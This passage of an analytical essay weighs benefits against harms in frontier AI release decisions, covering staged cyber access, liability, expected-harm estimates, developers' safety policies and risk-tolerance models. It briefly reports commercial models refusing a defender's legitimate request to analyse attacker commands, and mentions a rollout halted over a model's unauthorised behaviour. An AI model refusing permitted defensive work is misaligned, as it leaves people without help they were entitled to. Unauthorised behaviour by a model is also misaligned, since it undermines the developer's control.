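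The length of the window depends heavily on their assumptions. They had no data on c, so they tried a range of values and chose 0.05, a value at which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. At that value, the loss from 24 weeks of delay is 1.2 units. At about 0.145, that loss would cancel the entire saving, although a shorter window could still be worthwhile. The best window also depends on the number of flaws, and is 24 weeks with two flaws but 12 with one.

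The weekly probabilities are also guesses. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the probabilities from test results. When they varied the estimates according to the spread of the answers, a head start remained best in 80% to 95% of cases for each of four model upgrades. But the answers all came from one model and probably share its mistakes, so the spread likely understates the uncertainty.

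Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 large US firms that had access with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers also moved to code that the model had not reached. Those who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. Treating the problem as a race between one attacker and one defender omits this benefit.

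The evidence on attacks is weaker. The share of the firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell largely because the firms disclosed more flaws. Mosk also can't observe whether users installed the patches. Because nobody released Mythos Preview publicly at the start, the study can't show whether a head start works better than immediate public release, the comparison Landolt and colleagues make.

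### Liability during the head start

Defenders may not use a head start well if somebody else pays for the damage. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. The developer's head start gives the bank time to find and repair flaws, and the bank has a reason to use that time if it is liable for the harm.

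Partial liability is sometimes better for society than full liability. An attacker who expects repairs will hurry, which reduces what the bank gains by searching harder. Suppose making the bank pay for all the damage instead of half leads it to spend $3 million more on defence but reduces expected damage by only $2 million. Society would be $1 million worse off. A longer head start strengthens the case for higher liability, because the bank can do more of its work before the attacker begins, and full liability is best if the head start is long enough.

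Gans solves for liability and timing together. Depending on the inputs, the best choice is to withhold the model, stage access or release it immediately. When wider availability is worth more, it can justify both a shorter head start and weaker liability, so the result depends on how much somebody values availability. When both sides have better search tools, staged access is the right choice in more cases, but it should not necessarily last longer. These results apply when the bank starts with few exposed flaws.

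### Expected harm under each form of access

Anterola and colleagues want to compare developers' safety thresholds, some of which refer to a model's abilities and others to the harm it could do. They convert them all into expected harm per year using the calculation described earlier, multiplying the number of extra attempts by the probability of success, the damage per success and the exposure.

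For ransomware attacks on large companies, they start from 50,000 attempts a year and assume that a model like Mythos Preview adds 10%. If 60% of the 5,000 extra attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion under public access. They add up the harm from ten types of attack and then adjust the exposure for each form of access. The range comes from their low and high estimates of all cybercrime damage.

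| Form of access | Added harm a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public interface | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted access | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, a sum they take from a California law, although the law applies it to damage from a single incident. As of June 2026, the figures for both kinds of public interface exceeded $1 billion for the most advanced models. Vetted access is below $1 billion in the table, but they accept it only if audits confirm that the vetting works.

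The finding on public access holds even if the inputs change a lot. The 60% success rate comes from a simulated network attack that Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts. Multiplying estimates for the separate steps of such an attack gives 8.4%. Using that figure for both types of attack on large companies would lower the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, still far above the limit. The calculation also leaves out improvements in defence. Even if defenders completely offset the added harm from phishing, simple malware and other common attacks, about $18 billion would remain.

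The finding on vetted access is much less secure. Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure figures themselves, and vetted access would exceed the limit if vetting let through slightly more than three times as much harm as they assume. The limit is also extremely strict for public access. By the same calculation, a public model that could not complete the simulated attack at all would still add about $49.9 billion of harm a year. A developer that applied the limit consistently would therefore have to withdraw many older models too, whatever their benefits.

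### Several points for one model

The table gives invented figures for model A, which has a different point on the graph for each form of access. The added harm from open weights is assumed to be twice that from a public interface, as in Anterola and colleagues. Part of that increase comes from additional attackers, so 0.152 is the success rate that would result in the same harm at the number of attempts the panel assumed. The expert's net benefit is the beneficial uplift minus 6.25 times the harmful uplift.

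| Access to model A | Benefit, harm | Developer's score | Security expert's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.50, 0.048) | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Vetted users | (0.65, 0.06) | +0.19 | +0.075 |
| Public interface | (0.80, 0.10) | +0.24 | −0.025 |
| Open weights | (0.85, 0.152) | +0.06 | −0.300 |

When the only options were public access and withholding, the developer and the expert disagreed about model A. With more options, both prefer vetted access to withholding, and they disagree only about whether to widen access beyond that.

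A developer can also move between points over time. If model A spends six months with vetted users and the next eighteen on a public interface, the two-year average is about (0.76, 0.090). If all months count equally and the baseline stays fixed, the expert's net benefit is then exactly zero. The expert is therefore indifferent when the vetted stage lasts six months, and an interviewer could ask for that length directly. If defenders used those months to fix flaws, later harm would be lower and the expert could accept a shorter stage.

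Real programmes differ in whom they admit. According to the online publication Lawfare, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group, while OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers to a wider range of defenders. Lawfare adds that neither developer had a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the think tank IAPS, sets out three approaches to access and recommends favouring defenders under all of them.

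The benefit of each option is hard to predict. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion into its systems when commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands. It finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model on its own servers, according to Commey. For that task, the filters on public interfaces kept a defender from benefiting from the commercial models, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

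### Do calculations replace elicitation?

Each calculation contains at least one number that a developer could otherwise have asked a panel for.

| Work | Value judgement | Guess or forecast | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commey | Worth of wider benefits and of future years | How fast attackers find substitutes | Raising α/β from 1 to 2 changes release to control |
| Landolt and colleagues | Cost of a week's delay | Weekly chances of success | Two flaws instead of one double the best window |
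| Gans | Worth of wider availability | How productively each side searches | More valuable availability can shorten the head start and weaken liability |
| Anterola and colleagues | Limit of $1 billion a year | Attempts, damage and exposure | Tripling exposure brings vetted access to about the limit |

Better measurements can replace some of the guesses. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) gives AI agents paired tasks on 209 known flaws. One agent submits an attack and another submits a repair, and the paper then tests whether further attacks defeat the repairs. Results like these could show how much an AI model helps each side, but not how long attackers would need to get a substitute for it, which is one of six quantities Commey lists as unmeasured.

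No experiment can supply the value judgements, and they affect the results at least as much. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of inputs. Controlled access was the best policy in 25.3% of those with the slowest attackers and 12.9% of those with the fastest. It was best in 31.5% of those with the lowest values for the wider benefits of release and 6.5% of those with the highest. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend on the ranges of values Commey chose. Controlled access was best in 18.3% of all combinations, but in 7.7% with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

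Kaur's rule for test sizes has the same gap, because somebody first has to choose a value for L.

Calculations can still make elicitation easier by reducing it to the judgement that decides the case. Suppose α/β is 2 and attackers find substitutes at Commey's rate of 0.95 a year. With the other figures unchanged, open weights with safeguards are better than control only if their wider benefits, such as privacy and competition, are worth at least 0.33 units a year more than those of control. Commey assumes 0.26, which favours control. Commey also puts the harm from casual misuse of open weights without safeguards at 0.62 units a year, so an interviewer could ask panellists whether the additional benefits would make up for slightly more than half of that harm. The answer would show whether a panellist prefers release or control.

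## How developers set release thresholds now

No developer is known to have published an elicited indifference point, an equivalence contour or an odds-ratio criterion for releasing a model. The large developers instead publish frontier safety policies, in which they name dangerous capabilities and promise safeguards for models that have them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy and describes their shared aim as keeping risks "at an acceptable level". That wording does not specify whether a more useful model may carry more risk.

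The table compares four policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

| Developer | What triggers safeguards | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
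| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | Capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta | Deployment thresholds based on threat models | A leadership group (under Meta's 2025 framework, which this one replaced) |

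### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Anthropic used to state its release rule in terms of harm alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped the automatic pause in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

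Under the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has to include a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether and why the company believes "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". People make the same comparison when they name an indifference point, but Anthropic doesn't have to say how much benefit would justify a given level of risk. The determination also isn't tied to a particular release. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish an analysis of that model's risks, but it doesn't have to weigh the benefits again.

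Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry as a whole. Once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This standard limits harmful uplift and makes no allowance for benefit. Anthropic expects to meet the standard but doesn't guarantee it.

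The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide on their own and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make much of the risk unavoidable, the board and the trust have to approve the Risk Report, and Anthropic has to describe how its models compare with competitors' and the benefits of continuing. The approval requirement gives some protection against a baseline that rises with every release, because the people who want to use the higher baseline can't approve it alone.

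Anthropic also promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models capable of automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or nearly has such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards, so the limit on harm depends partly on what other companies do.

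### Thresholds without numbers

Even the triggers rest largely on judgement. One of Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.2 gave 16 participants a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that conclusion but wanted to know what result would have led to the opposite one.

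The threshold for automated research has caused more disagreement. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but conceded that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". METR later examined the company's evidence on models from July and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

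In November, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about where the research is heading. But outsiders could hardly have predicted either statement from test results. With a contour, they would at least know before the tests which results would count against release.

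### Benefit at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's policy dates from April 2025. In May 2026, the company still called it the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), but Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite it. The policy covers biological and chemical capabilities that are dangerous "in addition to unlocking discoveries", so OpenAI recognizes their dual use, but its test for release considers only harm. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

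According to The Decoder, OpenAI bases its approval decisions on reports about a model's capabilities and how well its safeguards work. Its policy covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. Requiring risks to be new sets a baseline, since dangers people already faced without the model don't count.

Developers can still weigh benefit informally. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Nobody outside OpenAI could use this description of the trade-off to predict its decision on the next model.

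Google DeepMind also defines its thresholds by dangerous capability. Benefit appears instead in Google's general AI Principles, which releases are supposed to follow. Since February 2025, those principles have called for models whose likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. "Substantially" suggests that Google wants a margin in favour of benefit, but the principles give no size for that margin and no method for putting benefits and risks on the same scale. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company's latest policy for a thin section on governance and for relying on internal judgement.

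Meta describes its framework as threat models, evaluation protocols and deployment thresholds. It applied the framework to Muse Spark, a model with what Meta calls broad reasoning abilities in dual-use areas of science, and tested the model's safety extensively before releasing it. These measures all limit risk, but none of them is a rule for deciding how much more risk is acceptable in a more useful model.

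### What past decisions reveal

If developers don't publish their exchange rates, an outsider might try to infer them from what they release. Suppose that a developer weighs benefit against harm at a constant rate r, and that a model changes benefit by Δb and harm by Δh, both positive. Then

release implies Δb ≥ r Δh, so r ≤ Δb/Δh;

withholding implies Δb ≤ r Δh, so r ≥ Δb/Δh.

In the invented example, releasing model A shows that r is at most 0.30/0.052, or about 5.8. Withholding model B shows that r is at least 0.35/0.122, or about 2.9. A developer with a rate of either 3 or 5.5 would make both decisions.

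Each decision gives only a bound on the exchange rate because the developer has to choose one option or the other. The ratio Δb/Δh equals the exchange rate only if the developer is exactly indifferent, and an outsider who sees a release can't tell whether the decision was easy or very close. More decisions can narrow the range only if some of the models happen to lie close to the contour.

The developer may also have no exchange rate. A developer that refused every model with a harm above 0.15 would also release model A and withhold model B, regardless of their benefits. The calculation also depends on the developer's own estimates of benefit and harm when it decided, which outsiders rarely know.

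### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, without having shown that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. These safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests about biology and chemistry, and tighter security for the model's weights. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since said the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. Anthropic's policy at the time of the release required it to make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold, so doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards.

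The decision implies that Anthropic considered the safeguards worth their cost. Let c be the benefit that they remove by blocking legitimate work, H the harm that they prevent if the model is dangerous, and p the probability that it is. Preferring the stricter safeguards then implies

r ≥ c/(pH).

Suppose the safeguards would reduce the benefit by 0.01 and, if the model were dangerous, prevent 0.05 of harm. If Anthropic thought there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous, its exchange rate was at least 1. If it thought the chance was 5%, the rate was at least 4. An outsider who doesn't know what probability Anthropic assigned can't calculate even this lower bound.

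Anthropic also preferred releasing the model to withholding it, which gives an upper bound. That bound depends on how much harm would get past the safeguards, which outsiders don't know either.

The cost c might be easier to measure, because a developer can count blocked requests and check how many were legitimate. Fable 5.2 still passes most biology research tasks to an older model, although Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer blocks in biology and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity than with the previous version, according to Help Net Security. But these figures don't show how many blocked requests were legitimate, or how much worse the older model's answers were. Anthropic also may not have weighed c against anything in 2025, since the policy required the safeguards regardless of c.

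### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and later released a public model with safeguards. It therefore preferred vetted access to either withholding the model or releasing it publicly straight away, and this decision gives an upper and a lower bound on its indifference point between benefit and harm.

In the earlier example of model A, vetted access would give a benefit of 0.65 and a harm of 0.06, and a public interface would give 0.80 and 0.10. A developer that prefers vetted access to withholding the model accepts 0.012 more harm for 0.15 more benefit, so r is at most 12.5. If it also prefers vetted access to public access, it gives up 0.15 of benefit to avoid 0.04 of harm, so r is at least 3.75. The range from 3.75 to 12.5 includes the security expert's rate of 6.25, but also rates as different as 4 and 12.

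A later public release can narrow the range. Suppose new filters change the public option to (0.78, 0.075) and the developer then releases the model publicly. The developer accepts 0.015 more harm than under vetted access for 0.13 more benefit, so r is at most about 8.7. Combining the two decisions assumes that the developer's values, its forecasts of attacks and the baseline did not change between them. The lower bound of 3.75 would also be too high if defenders used the vetted period to fix flaws, because part of the gain from waiting would then be a reduction in later harm.

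It isn't clear which benefits Anthropic gave up by holding back Mythos. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, says the company held the model back for four months. Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But that is a loss to Anthropic, and partly a gain for its competitors. The contour measures how much benefit to legitimate users would make up for a harm, so an outsider who put the lost lead on the benefit axis would instead be estimating how much commercial advantage Anthropic gives up to avoid that harm.

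Anthropic has since paused the general release of newer frontier models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes this to safeguards that aren't yet strong enough to prevent misuse. Amodei called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches is sceptical, noting that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out three weeks before the announcement and that Anthropic's current products arrived on schedule. How much benefit Anthropic gives up by waiting matters because almost anyone would wait if Δb were close to zero, so a developer that gives up little reveals only a weak lower bound.

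Amodei would probably object to reading the decisions this way. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that AI has no fixed probability of disaster to weigh against its benefits, because developers can change the size of the risks. On the graph, a developer would first look for safeguards that move a model to a lower level of harm, then ask whether its benefit is large enough. That seems sensible, and it explains why a developer might delay a model that it would release if no better safeguards were coming. But Amodei accepts that risks never fall to exactly zero, so a developer still has to decide how much of the remaining harm the benefit justifies.

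### Evo 2

Developers of biological models can make a similar choice before training. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all the main branches of life, can predict the effects of mutations and propose new sequences. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners published the model's weights in February 2025. They had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes humans, other animals and plants) from the training data, and found that the model performed poorly on these viruses.

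The Evo 2 team therefore made the model less useful to researchers who study human viruses, perhaps to develop vaccines or antiviral drugs, so that it would also be less useful to anyone who wants to make a dangerous virus. If the team weighed the two, its exchange rate was at least the benefit lost divided by the harm avoided. The harm avoided is hard to estimate because the model's weights are open, so other people can retrain it on the genomes the team left out. If the team expected many people to do so, it gave up the same benefit to avoid less harm, which implies a higher rate.

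The team's decision to publish the filtered model is less informative. If the filtered model adds almost no harm, Δb/Δh is very large and the upper bound rules out almost no values. The team might also have followed a simple rule against training on dangerous viruses, without estimating what researchers would lose.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and doesn't include benefit. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it that summer, while Meta refused. OpenAI has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the code and a California law.

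Developers that follow the code's chapter on safety and security must explain how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, they define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on what the model can do, and add a safety margin for uncertainty. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take further measures, such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model.

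Under the code, each developer decides which tier is acceptable and must justify the choice. The code doesn't set an exchange rate or require anyone to weigh benefits. A developer that wanted to use a contour would therefore still have to determine separately that the risk was acceptable. This requirement would work like the fixed harm limit that EffTox adds to its contours.

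## Whether benefit may offset catastrophic harm

On an equivalence contour, a large enough benefit makes up for some extra harm. Under a fixed harm limit, benefit no longer counts once harm passes a set level. The choice between them matters most when a model might help someone kill thousands or millions of people.

### The case for trading off

The case for letting benefit offset even catastrophic harm begins with the cost of withholding. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this point furthest. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that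 of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

With a gain of only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom's later calculations allow for people's dislike of risk and for the option of waiting until the technology is safer. In many of them, the best choice is a short pause before launch. A single dual-use model offers far less than 1,360 extra years of life, but withholding it can still delay a treatment or a discovery.

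The next premise, that every release rule implies some exchange rate, is true only in the weaker sense that every rule determines how much benefit the developer will give up to avoid harm. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already implicitly judge the value of human life through what they deploy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly treats each of one company's capability thresholds as an implicit risk tolerance. But a developer that applies only a fixed limit has no ordinary exchange rate, because it accepts extra harm below the limit without requiring extra benefit and accepts no harm above the limit, however large the benefit.

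Finally, people can criticise a rate that a developer states. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), put the value of preventing one death at about £1 million for cost-benefit analysis. HSE took the figure from appraisals of road schemes and thought higher values appropriate for risks people particularly dread. Anyone who finds £1 million too low can propose another number. When a developer doesn't state its rate, critics can object to a particular release, but they can't tell whether the next decision follows the same rule.

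### Jones's growth model

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for economic growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society decides only how long to use the AI. Jones says the risk figures are completely made up.

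The answer depends on the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

where c is consumption per person and u(c) the utility it brings. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. Another year of AI costs δ × v(c), where δ is the yearly extinction risk, and gains g, the growth rate. Society should therefore continue until

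v(c) = g/δ = 0.10/0.01 = 10.

How soon v rises from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents with γ. Under logarithmic utility, where γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If consumption c is 1 today, v equals 6 + ln c, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for v to reach 10. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so society accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

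If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value faster. Then v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

| γ | Growth in consumption | Years of AI use | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. This is below v, which is already 6, so society should not use the AI at all under any of the three values of γ. Doubling the yearly risk, which is an invented number, therefore reduces the acceptable risk under logarithmic utility from 33% to zero.

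In a second model, all of the extinction risk comes at the moment society adopts AI. Jones calculates the indifference point, the risk at which adopting AI and forgoing it are equally good.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, utility has an upper bound not far above its present level, so even infinite consumption justifies little more risk than 10% growth does. The invented developer's contour is also bounded, at a harm of 0.20, unlike a contour with a constant odds ratio. But a bound on the value of consumption matters much less when the benefit is longer life, which directly offsets the risk of death. At γ = 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%.

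Many people would reject a 29% chance of extinction however large the benefit. The figure is high partly because the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people disagree, and that their view could lead to lower limits. The model also leaves out spending on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight.

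*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) varies the date of extinction instead of its probability. In one of its scenarios, extinction would have to be at least 196 years away for a planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 (between Jones's first two values of γ) to accept AI that was certain to cause it.

### Harms that some people will not trade

Some people have no indifference point for catastrophic harm. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Haggstrom expects most people would refuse to name any chance of an AI apocalypse that a 1,000-year life would justify. HSE also recognises that some people consider certain hazards morally unacceptable. If h includes any added chance of mass death, V(b, h) is below V(b₀, h₀) for such a person however large the benefit, so an interviewer can't find an indifference point to plot.

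The usual reply is that withholding a model can also add to the chance of mass death. If the model would help researchers develop vaccines, withholding it might make a deadly pandemic more likely. Someone who gives absolute priority to avoiding mass death would then have to choose whichever option made it less likely, even by one in a trillion, and ignore everything else, which few people would accept. However, a person can consistently hold that causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them, and no interview can show that this view is mistaken.

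Other people can't compare the options at all. They may not know how to weigh a scientific discovery against a life, for example. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. The interviewer can detect this as before, by slightly improving one option and seeing whether the person can now choose. The interviewer should record "no benefit would be enough" and "I can't compare them" as separate answers. If most of a panel gives the first answer, that is a reason to adopt a fixed limit. The second answer isn't a reason to release or withhold the model, so the panel would have to discuss that benefit separately.

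### Small probabilities and hidden tails

Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe precisely. Koessler and colleagues point out that past AI incidents provide little data, so researchers depend on models and expert judgement. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) says such estimates may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Suppose the yearly chance that a model causes 10 million deaths is somewhere between one in 100 million and one in 10,000. The expected number of deaths is then between 0.1 and 1,000 a year. If the model saves 100 lives a year, the estimate can't show whether it does more good than harm.

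*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that a developer can't rank releasing a model against withholding it if both carry an infinite expected loss. Even a negligible chance that the model causes an existential catastrophe seems to make the risk of release infinitely severe, but withholding it also leaves some chance of extinction from other causes.

A fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe doesn't avoid the problem, because the developer needs the same estimate to apply the limit. A capability threshold does avoid it, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises these thresholds for capturing mainly the possibility of harm and often neglecting context, such as which attackers are active. A developer using one could treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster the same as a one-in-a-billion chance. Uncertainty is therefore a better reason to add a safety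 margin, as Raman and colleagues recommend, than to ignore benefit. With a wide margin, the developer in the example would assume 1,000 expected deaths and withhold the model.

An average can also hide the worst outcomes. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of 10 million deaths gives an average of 10 deaths a year, the same as ten separate fatal accidents every year. Dutch nuclear regulators distinguish between such cases. As Koessler and colleagues report, they limit the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people to

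10⁻⁵ / N².

The regulators limit the chance of an accident to one in 100,000 if it would kill 10 people and one in a billion if it would kill 1,000. If they cared only about the average number of deaths, they would set the limit for the larger accident at one in 10 million. They therefore treat each death in the larger accident as 100 times as bad as a death in the smaller one. A panel's contour could reflect the same concern, as long as the interviewer asks about the size of each disaster as well as the average number of deaths.

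### Consent, open weights and inflated benefits

Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In Gilson (2024), *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, Jones warns that AI entrepreneurs may be more willing to gamble than the average person, so leaving the decision to developers could mean accepting more risk than most people would choose. Withholding a model also affects people without their consent, so a lack of consent can't decide the matter alone, but it can justify a stricter limit. HSE, for example, suggests a maximum yearly risk of death of one in 1,000 for workers, but one in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them.

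One objection is that a developer who publishes a model's weights can't undo the mistake if the model turns out to be dangerous. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case publishing its weights brings 10 units of benefit, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing them does 80 units of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1, which is better than never publishing. But if a year's delay loses 1 unit and reveals whether the model is safe, waiting and publishing only if it is safe has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to wait when the developer expects to learn something, but showing this still requires weighing benefit against harm.

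A developer can also inflate the benefits. Model B has a harm of 0.17 and a true benefit of 0.85. It fails on the invented developer's contour, where the highest acceptable harm at that benefit is 0.165. If the developer claimed a benefit of 0.90, the highest acceptable harm would rise to about 0.178, and the model would pass. With a fixed harm limit of 0.15, the model would fail at either benefit.

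Developers have a reason to understate harm under either rule. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or require companies to bring in outside assessors and have different people estimate each step towards a disaster. Regulators could check claims about benefit in the same way, but only if the benefits appear soon enough to measure. A promise of a cure in ten years is much harder to check, so regulators should give such promises little weight.

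### A tolerable region below a ceiling

Safety engineers have long combined fixed limits with trade-offs. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes three criteria that regulators use, alone or together, and identifies a problem with relying on any one of them. Fixed limits on individual risk can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk. Requiring state-of-the-art protection everywhere would, for example, force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as pharmaceutical factories.

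HSE's own framework divides risks into three regions. In the top region, which is unacceptable, HSE rules out an activity "whatever the level of benefits" unless it can be made safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the middle region, which is tolerable, people accept a risk to secure some benefit. In the bottom region, risks are low enough that HSE usually asks for no further action unless reasonably practicable measures are available. The bottom region covers individual risks of death below about one in a million per year.

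Risks in the tolerable region must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE traces the idea to *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, a case about whether a mine's owners should have secured the roof and sides of a road. Koessler and colleagues note that industries around the world now use ALARP, although critics call it vague and say it can stifle innovation. In 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors, but did not intend to change the principles of its framework.

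ALARP compares the cost of each safeguard with the risk it removes, but it doesn't directly test whether the activity's benefit justifies the risk that remains. A developer that used an indifference contour below a fixed limit would add that test.

### A one-in-a-million chance of mass death

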